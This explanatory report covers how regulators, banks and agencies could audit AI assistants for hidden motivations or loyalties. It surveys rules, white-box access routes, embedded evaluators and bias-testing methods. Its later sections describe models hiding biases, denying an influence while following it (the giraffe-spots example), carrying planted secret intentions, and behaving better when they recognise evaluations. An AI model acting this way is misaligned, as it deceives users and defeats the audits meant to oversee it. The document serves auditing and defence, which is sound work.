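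Reviewers under E-23 may evaluate how explainable the "model workings" are. This wording comes closer to addressing a model's internals than anything in the American texts, but OSFI does not tell institutions how to evaluate this, and the required level of explainability varies with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. An institution may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it adds other controls or justifies the decision. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach. A Canadian bank could therefore use a closed model that nobody outside the developer has inspected, but it would have to record why it found that acceptable, an instruction with no equivalent for American banks.

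The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied model-risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so the principles can cover AI assistants. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has chosen to rely on existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. These include a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas.

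Accountability of this kind works only if the responsible people can tell when something is wrong. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, expressed doubts about relying on human review of AI. *The Illusion of Choice* reports a drop in people's accuracy, which supports those doubts.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published proposed guidelines on AI risk management for consultation in November 2025. Under the guidelines, which cover generative AI and agents, institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, and apply controls to match, including controls for fairness, explainability, human oversight and testing. As in Canada, each institution would decide how much explanation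 a use needs, and could use a white-box test to help provide it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk according to their use. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, setting prices or assessing risk for life and health insurance, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, helping judges research or apply the law, trying to influence elections, and recruiting staff. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

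The list covers only some of the uses where hidden motivations are hardest to detect. It exempts financial fraud detection and does not mention investment advice, sorting money-laundering alerts or evaluating bids. The Act does not apply to systems that states use only for defence or national security.

For a listed use, the provider must manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. A bank that turns a general-purpose assistant into a credit assessor may itself become the provider, with all these duties, even though it cannot inspect the model's internals.

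Providers of most of these systems assess their own compliance with the Act. Authorities can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. For some biometric systems, an outside body performs the assessment and can gain access to the trained model and its parameters under similar conditions. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty might argue that tests without internal access are insufficient for finding one, but a regulator would first need some ground for suspicion.

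Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. It can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It may request access through the model's ordinary interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and may appoint independent experts. This is probably the strongest legal route to a white-box test of a closed model in these jurisdictions, but a bank or ministry cannot invoke it for its own purchase, and the Commission has no duty to look for the motive that would matter to that buyer.

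### US federal agencies and their suppliers

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies are managed, set the American rules for public bodies. Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, covers the use of AI. If a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide for human oversight and appeals. Memorandum M-25-22, of the same month, covers purchasing, and neither memorandum requires a white-box test.

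The extra testing applies only to uses that agencies place in the stricter category. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that followed this advice could rank applicants with a systematically biased model without having to do the extra testing. The EU, by contrast, treats recruitment as high-risk.

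The third memorandum, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, addresses something very like a hidden motivation. It applies two principles to the language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

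An undisclosed political bias that someone deliberately planted in a model would break the neutrality rule. The rule does not cover a bias the model absorbed from training data, or a secret preference for a contractor, since that is neither partisan nor ideological. The truth-seeking principle might cover some of these cases, but only where the biased answer is also untruthful.

The evidence agencies collect is poorly suited to detecting a violation. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an agency must ask a vendor for an acceptable-use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad outputs, and model, system or data cards summarising training, risks and test scores. A model card would not reveal a hidden slant, because a developer would leave out one it had planted and could not include one it didn't know about. User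 reports would be more useful, but they depend on somebody noticing the slant in individual answers.

Agencies may ask for more, including details of training after the initial stage, the vendor's own evaluations, and any changes that third parties have made to the model. Knowing about third-party changes is useful because a reseller or contractor could introduce a loyalty without the original developer's knowledge. But ExecutiveGov reports that OMB also told agencies to avoid terms that would force vendors to disclose model weights. Agencies could still arrange a white-box test on the developer's premises, but running one on their own computers would go against the official advice, at least with closed models.

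Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these principles into their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027. In the autumn, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, issued an AI contract clause without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the same principles that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

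Suppliers had objected to drafts of the GSA clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics and reports that their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Such an exclusion would affect auditing as well as competition, because models with public weights are the ones an agency can inspect without permission.

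### Should the law require an internal audit?

One argument for a legal requirement is that a mid-sized bank lacks the bargaining power to persuade a leading developer to open its model, and developers now give some evaluators access only voluntarily. A regulator could make access a condition of selling to banks or public bodies. One thorough audit could then serve every customer of the same model, whereas today each would have to negotiate its own. SR 11-7 warned about risks that affect several models at once, and an assistant shared by hundreds of banks is an extreme case.

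The same guidance held that a model's developer is an important source of information but cannot be the only one. Supporters of mandatory audits can fairly ask why that principle should stop applying when the model is a language model. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are urging Congress to set stricter rules on AI agents, unlike the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance. Their request concerns AI agents in general, so Congress could meet it without requiring anyone to read a model's activations.

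Opponents reply that the science is too immature. Auditors sometimes miss motives that researchers have planted, and no regulator has defined what counts as a pass. A requirement written now might produce certificates that banks treat as proof of safety. It could also fix today's methods in law, favour the few developers that can afford the process, and leave small banks with fewer models to choose from. Because developers update their models frequently, a certificate might describe a version that customers no longer use.

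Regulators share some of this caution. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as listing "lack of explainability" and still-evolving validation methods among the problems of advanced AI. The three federal agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI before writing anything more specific. Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argues that examiners can make progress in the meantime with existing tools.

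The argument that auditing methods are immature is convincing against a rule that a model must pass an internal audit, but much weaker as a reason to do nothing, because it also applies to using the model. In the same report that described validation as unsettled, the OCC expected that banks might expand their use of generative AI for material financial decisions. Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not validate a model before using it had to record that fact, tell senior management, and compensate with other controls. If the tools for finding hidden motivations are unreliable, the same reasoning supports tighter limits on what an assistant may decide.

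A narrower rule would fit the evidence better. A regulator could require developers to give qualified auditors access to their models for the few uses where output tests cannot show whether an assistant has a hidden motive, such as large procurements and money-laundering alerts. The auditors would have to report which motives they looked for, which methods they used, and how often those methods succeed on models with known flaws. The buyer would still have to decide whether that was enough. The rule would impose costs, and it might be premature if the methods work badly on the newest models. But it would not need a pass mark, which nobody yet knows how to set, and the audit reports would give regulators evidence they could eventually use to set one.

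## Getting access to the model's internals

Banks and ministries usually rent access to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret. Their software sends text to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls and gets text back. The weights and activations stay on those computers, and the activations normally last only while the model is processing the text. A customer that sees only outputs therefore can't run any white-box test, however good its specialists are.

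A buyer has four ways around this problem. It can download and inspect an open-weight model instead, rely on the developer's system card (the report on tests and risks published with a new model), rely on an outside evaluator working inside the developer, or negotiate its own access by contract.

| Route | What the inspector can see | Who inspects | Cost to the buyer | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
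| Open-weight model | All weights and activations, but rarely the training data | The buyer, or any auditor it hires | Hardware and specialists | High, since the developer has no say | The buyer's data stay in house, and it can publish what it finds |
| System card | The buyer sees only what the developer publishes | Mostly the developer's own staff | None | Low | The developer decides what to leave out |
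| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show, sometimes including unreleased models | The evaluator's staff, at the developer | None | Mixed, since the developer controls access | The developer can redact the report |
| Access by contract | Whatever the contract grants | An auditor both sides accept | The auditor's fee and any charge by the developer | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Both sides have secrets to protect |

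### Inspecting an open-weight model

An auditor with a copy of the weights can record the model's activations on a loan application, then run the same application again with those activations changed, without asking the developer for anything. The loan files stay on the bank's own computers. The bank should guard the recorded activations as closely as the files, since tools already exist that translate activations into readable text.

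A second auditor can download an open-weight model and check the first auditor's findings, but normally only the developer can do this with a closed model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The main costs are hardware and specialists' time. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and needs a cluster of specialised processors, while a model with 20 billion takes up 40 gigabytes and can run on a single large processor. Saved activations also need storage. If a model has 60 layers and each produces 7,000 numbers per word fragment, the activations for a file of 10,000 fragments take up about 8.4 gigabytes, so an auditor will usually want to save them from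 only a few layers.

Even complete access to a model's weights doesn't show how they came about. An auditor who found a bias toward large companies might not be able to tell whether it came from a faulty reward, lopsided news coverage in the training data, or someone planting it deliberately.

The usual objection to open-weight models is that they are less capable. DeepSeek said its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A gap of a few months matters more than it used to, even to an organisation that takes half a year to approve new software. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true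 figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At twice the old rate, a model six months behind Anthropic's is about as far behind in capability as a model a year behind was before.

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for some tasks than others. A bank that wants help sorting money-laundering alerts should first test whether an open-weight model sorts them well enough, because the bank would then have access to the model's internals. Some buyers will object to open-weight models for other reasons, such as the Chinese government narratives that NIST found in DeepSeek's answers. A buyer that chooses a closed model can't audit an open-weight model as a substitute, because the two have different weights and may have learned different motives.

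### Relying on the developer's own report

A system card is free to read, and the developer's staff can run tests that no outsider can. But they choose the tests and decide which results to publish.

Some of the published evidence comes from outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions saved during training) since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed dangers such as long-running autonomous action, deception, laboratory work and cyberattacks. Those tests help judge how dangerous a model is in general, but a bank worried that a model favors one insurance partner would learn little from them.

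A developer's public account can also be more confident than its private one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but didn't show how close it was to two. If a developer reports that it "found no evidence" of hidden loyalties, a bank should therefore ask how hard the developer looked and how sure it was.

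Outside review can improve a developer's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. But a reviewer who works from the developer's documents still depends on what the developer included in them.

### Outside evaluators inside the developer

Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving "employee-like access" to a six-person team from METR. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station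 inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while banks have no power to remove their examiners.

METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Redacting architecture information could make a white-box audit harder to report, because a finding may be hard to explain without describing the part of the model it came from.

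Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the estimate of doubled progress. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The rights may have been broader because METR began this work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on redacted evidence.

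METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had much lighter redactions. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions marked in the text. A buyer should read such a statement before the findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors have disclosed about their work:

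- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
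- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals, will analyse those internals to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

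Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on unreleased models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

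Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. A buyer should give more weight to an assessor whose main audience is the public, though this is not a criticism of Goodfire's methods.

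These assessments give a buyer better evidence than a system card, because someone other than the developer has looked at the model and can say what the developer withheld. But the evaluators chose their questions with the developers, and those questions are mostly about whether a model deceives or subverts the company that made it. None of the OpenAI pilots is designed to test whether a model favours a particular bidder. Goodfire's is the only one of the four that focuses on the model's internals, so an "embedded assessment" is not necessarily a white-box test.

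### Negotiating access by contract

A buyer that wants its own question about a model answered has to negotiate with the developer. In the most practical arrangement, an independent auditor runs the buyer's test cases through the model at the developer's premises, records and alters the activations, and takes away only the results. The developer keeps the weights, its main trade secret, and the buyer gets findings about the model it uses.

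If the developer refuses to give an auditor access to the model's internals, its own staff could run the tests and send back the results. The buyer would then have to trust an interested party, but could check the staff's work by having them run the same tools on a second model. The auditor would plant a flaw in that model beforehand without telling the staff what it was.

The buyer has information to protect too. Real loan files contain personal data, so invented cases are safer. The buyer may also want to hide which motive it suspects, because a developer that knew the test cases could train the model to pass them.

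Current projects give a rough idea of the labour involved. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend up to 24 person-months at OpenAI. An audit for one motive in one system should take less time, but a bank can't expect a nonprofit to do it for free.

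Because of that cost, and because a single mid-sized bank has little bargaining power, several customers of the same model have good reason to commission an audit together. They could split the cost of auditing the original model and pay separately for audits of their own versions.

### Defining the system under audit

Before the audit starts, the buyer and the auditor have to agree on the exact version of the model to be audited, because a developer may offer several versions under one product name and replace them without the customer noticing. For an open-weight model, the auditor can compute a checksum of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. For a closed model, the developer has to confirm that the version the auditor saw is the one it serves to the buyer. The auditor can also save the model's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts and run the same prompts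 again later. Small differences in the answers are normal, but a large shift suggests that something has changed.

The deployer's instructions are also part of the system, and they were the source of the airline sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who reads the activations without the bank's instructions in place is not studying the system as the bank's customers will use it.

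Tools and data add more text to the model's input. If a bank's AI investment adviser searches a library of research notes written mostly by the bank's own fund managers, its advice may lean toward the bank's funds even if the model itself has no such preference. The auditor therefore needs the same search tool, a frozen copy of the library, and any memory the assistant keeps between conversations.

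A bank that fine-tunes an assistant on its past loan decisions may teach it the prejudices of its former loan officers, and an audit completed before that training could not have found them. If the bank uses the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer normally holds the new weights too, so the contract has to cover access to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

An audit of the base model (here, the developer's original before any customer has adapted it) may therefore miss a motive that the deployed system has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks from developers' internal use of AI depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Auditing the base model is still worthwhile because a loyalty in its weights may survive fine-tuning and reach every customer,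 but the buyer also needs an audit of its own finished system.

### Contract terms to ask for

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside developers may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A buyer's contract can address each of these problems before the work begins. Several of the following terms adapt ones that OpenAI or Anthropic has already accepted:

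- The developer identifies the exact model version, confirms that the buyer receives that version, and gives notice before changing it.
- The developer discloses any instructions, filters or fine-tuning that it or a reseller has added.
- The auditor may record and alter activations in both the original model and the buyer's finished system, with the buyer's instructions, tools and data in place.
- If the auditor finds a suspicious motive, the developer provides the training records needed to trace it.
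- The buyer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer may object only on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflict of interest.
- The developer does not train on the test cases or show them to the staff who train its models.
- The developer may redact only categories of information listed in advance, and never because a finding is unfavourable. The buyer receives the full report in confidence.
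- The auditor may state publicly what access it requested, what the developer refused, and how that affected the conclusions.
- Disputes about access or redaction go to a named executive or board committee within a fixed number of days.
- The buyer may repeat the audit after any significant change, and may suspend or end the contract without penalty if the auditor confirms an undisclosed motive.

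## Testing behaviour before looking inside

Once the buyer and the auditor have agreed exactly which system to audit, they should test its behaviour before anyone reads its activations. These are black-box tests, so a bank can run them through the interface it already pays for. The auditor can use the results to decide what to look for inside the model. The results also serve as a baseline, because a white-box test is worth running only if it finds something the model's answers had not already revealed. That baseline can be hard to beat. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated auditor various tools for finding behaviours planted in models, and the auditor did best with black-box tools.

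### Listing suspicions

The auditor starts by asking who could gain from a biased answer. For an assistant that recommends investment funds, the candidates include the developer, the bank that deploys it, the fund companies whose documents it reads, and any contractor that fine-tuned it. For each candidate, the auditor writes down what an assistant biased in that party's favour would do differently. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) lists several possibilities, such as presenting promotion of the developer's own products as neutral advice, adding a poor option to make another look better, playing down the price, or recommending one product where several would suit.

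Customer complaints cannot replace this list, because customers may not notice that an assistant is steering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored title 61.2% of the time when an AI assistant promoted it and 22.4% of the time when a search engine did. Most did not notice the steering, and fewer than 10% noticed it when the assistant had been instructed to conceal it. People may be more careful with their savings than with a free book, but a bank should not assume that they will be.

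Auditors should test for bias against a model's developer as well as bias in its favour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. A test that looked only for favouritism toward the developer would have missed Gemini's bias.

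### Building matched pairs

In an invented example, a bank suspects that its AI fund adviser favours issuer A over issuer B. The auditor prepares 400 cases, each with a different client and fund, and writes two versions of each that differ only in the issuer's name. The adviser sees each version in a separate conversation and either recommends the fund or does not. It recommends only issuer A's version in 80 pairs and only issuer B's in 32. In the other 288, it recommends both versions or neither.

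The assistant therefore recommends A's version more often by (80 − 32) / 400, or 12 percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor uses McNemar's test, which considers only the 112 pairs where the answer changed. If the name made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, with 56 on each side. The statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

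$$\chi^2 = \frac{(80 - 32)^2}{80 + 32} = \frac{2304}{112} \approx 20.6$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value above 20.6 about six times in a million. The true gap is probably between 7 and 17 points. An auditor who tests 50 suspicions should expect two or three to exceed 3.84 by chance. Auditors usually correct for this by dividing the one-in-twenty standard by 50, which raises the threshold to about 10.8. This result still exceeds it.

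The result shows that the issuer's name shifts the recommendations towards A, but not why. Issuer A may simply be better known. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But a customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. The auditor should therefore also compare A with an equally famous issuer, then lower B's fee in small steps until the preference disappears. If a trivial difference in fees removes it, the bias will seldom cost a real client much.

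The auditor also cannot tell from this result where the preference comes from, but can narrow it down by rerunning the pairs without the bank's instructions or without the library of fund documents.

The calculation assumes 400 independent cases. If the auditor had written 20 cases and reworded each 20 times, 20.6 would greatly overstate the evidence. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) proposes treating the case as the unit of analysis, using several names for each group, and reporting how much answers vary by chance and the smallest effect the test could detect. In the fund example, with 112 changed answers, a gap of less than about 5 points would not have passed even the 3.84 mark, so a clean result would not have ruled out a bias of 3 points.

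### Making the setting resemble real work

A bias that a simple test misses may appear when the auditor adds ordinary details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants and told them not to discriminate. In a simple version, the models showed almost no racial or gender bias. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. In one setting, the bias disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the hiring became more selective.

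Newer models may show less bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. Their prompts were short and had little of the context that brought out the bias in the earlier study, so the results do not contradict each other. This gives a bank another reason to test its fund adviser in its full working setup.

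The order in which options are listed can also affect the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate on the list gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. The auditor should therefore rotate the order of the funds. The auditor can also plant a known bias in some of the results to check that the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered a planted difference of half a place almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish a difference of a tenth of a place from zero.

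### Letting a model search for biases

People tend to test for biases they already suspect. A second model can write hundreds of varied prompts, run them on the assistant and return the answers for the auditor to compare. The auditor can give this model a hint, such as "retirement savings", to direct the search.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a program to find the unmentioned biases in their tests of loan, hiring and admissions decisions. It works as follows:

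1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes details that might affect a decision. This model does not see any of the audited model's answers.
2. For each detail, it writes two versions of the applications, one with the detail and one without. Another model discards details whose versions also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.
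3. It drops any detail that the audited model regularly cites as a reason, since that influence is not hidden.
4. It runs McNemar's test on the rest, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. It stops early when the evidence is strong or when a clear result has become very unlikely, which saves about a third of the requests.

On the loan task, five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points without citing gender as a reason. Three favoured applicants with good English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of those also favoured formally written applications. A compliance officer might well not have thought to check for bias based on writing style.

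To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The program detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It missed the remaining secret biases because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. Biases from training may be subtler than ones written into an instruction, so the detection rate could be lower in practice. About a third of the biases flagged in the main experiments had margins of error that included zero, so an auditor should treat a flag as a lead and test it again on new cases.

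The search is limited to the ideas the proposing model generates, which are unlikely to include a small contractor's name or a secret trigger phrase. The auditor can add such ideas by hand from the list of who could gain.

### Comparing decisions with reasons

Next, the auditor reads the assistant's reasons in the pairs where the decision changed. Suppose the fund adviser cites the issuer in 20 of its 112 changed pairs. That is 18%, below the 30% limit that Arcuschin and colleagues use to call a bias unmentioned. Even if all 20 were among the 48 surplus pairs in A's favour, that would leave 28 in which the assistant did not disclose the influence. Betley and colleagues similarly subtract every disclosure that could explain a model's bias before they count the rest as hidden.

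An assistant can mention an influence and still mislead users about whether it affected the answer. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was below 40 million. In one run, the model's summarised reasoning started at 54 million and worked down through 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while the model insisted that the threshold had no effect. Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming to benefit the good cause. The test is artificial, but an auditor of an AI fund adviser should likewise distinguish between disclosing that the bank has a conflict of interest and admitting that the conflict affected the advice.

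A model can also give unequal reasons for equal decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 8,373 real mortgage applications. Each model received every application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income. Three of the models refused applications more often when they listed the actual neighbourhood. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, one model refused 54.7% with the actual neighbourhood and 34.0% with the mostly white one.

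The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions on both versions. But when it refused both versions of those New York applications, it gave "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% for the white one. An applicant cannot correct or dispute a reason like that, and the model would have passed a test that counted only refusals. Instructions to avoid discrimination made the disparity in "Other" more common across the four models. The prompts lacked credit scores and other facts that underwriters normally have, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood, and the effects may differ in size in a bank's system.

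A model's stated reasons are sometimes true but too incomplete to be useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases where a model's reasoning contains no false cause for its choice, but nobody could have predicted the choice from it.

### Detecting a hidden intention in ordinary answers

To use matched pairs, auditors need a detail to vary. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests a method that works on ordinary answers instead. It uses a second model, called a base model, which Amram defines as one that has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

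Amram gave an assistant model a system prompt saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully for now. The model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious. The base model calculated how probable each remaining answer was after two different introductions, one describing an assistant with a secret wish to harm and one describing an ordinary assistant. For an answer $x$ to a question $q$, the score is

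$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid h_{\text{harm}}, q) - \log P(x \mid h_{\text{ordinary}}, q)$$

where $h$ is the introduction. A positive score means that the answer fits the harmful description better. One answer reveals little, so Amram added up the scores of 30.

These totals ranked a set of answers from the secretly harmful assistant above a set from the ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram instead asked a model directly which assistant had written the answers, the figure was 48% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for the model that had written them. Scoring with a base model from a different developer still gave 82%, so an auditor might be able to test a closed model by scoring its answers with an open-weight one.

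The method is not ready to certify a fund adviser, and for now it is better suited to ranking suspicions than to confirming them. Amram used small models and put the intentions in the system prompt, whereas a planted loyalty might be in the weights. None of the intentions was commercial. The auditor also has to guess the intention fairly precisely. An introduction that mentioned only "a hidden intention" also flagged an assistant told to love owls, so it mostly detected that the model had received some instruction. Given six possible system prompts, the method identified the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

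### When the model recognises the test

All these tests are weaker if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model mentions it. It can make a model look better than it is. The bias fell on average when Betley and colleagues added a note to the giraffe prompt and similar ones saying that the prompt was an evaluation.

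Models can easily recognise matched pairs when they see both versions together. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, and the models ranked all four applicants equally every time. When later asked what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference, but a test that always ends in a tie cannot reveal one. When the researchers mixed the names among applications of different quality, the models called the request a fairness test in only 2% of their answers.

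Showing each version in a separate conversation, as in the fund example, removes the most obvious clue that the assistant is being tested, but others remain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the task from clues in its environment. An AI fund adviser might notice that a client's file is implausibly tidy, or that its usual search tool is missing.

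Real conversations lack many of the clues that a model is being tested. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts, classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones. A bank could replay its own clients' conversations up to the point where they ask for a fund, changing only the issuer's name to see whether the assistant favours one issuer.

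Replaying conversations can underestimate misbehaviour or miss it entirely. The OpenAI team's forecast for one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay did not fully match the live system. A loyalty that appears once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a sample of one million.

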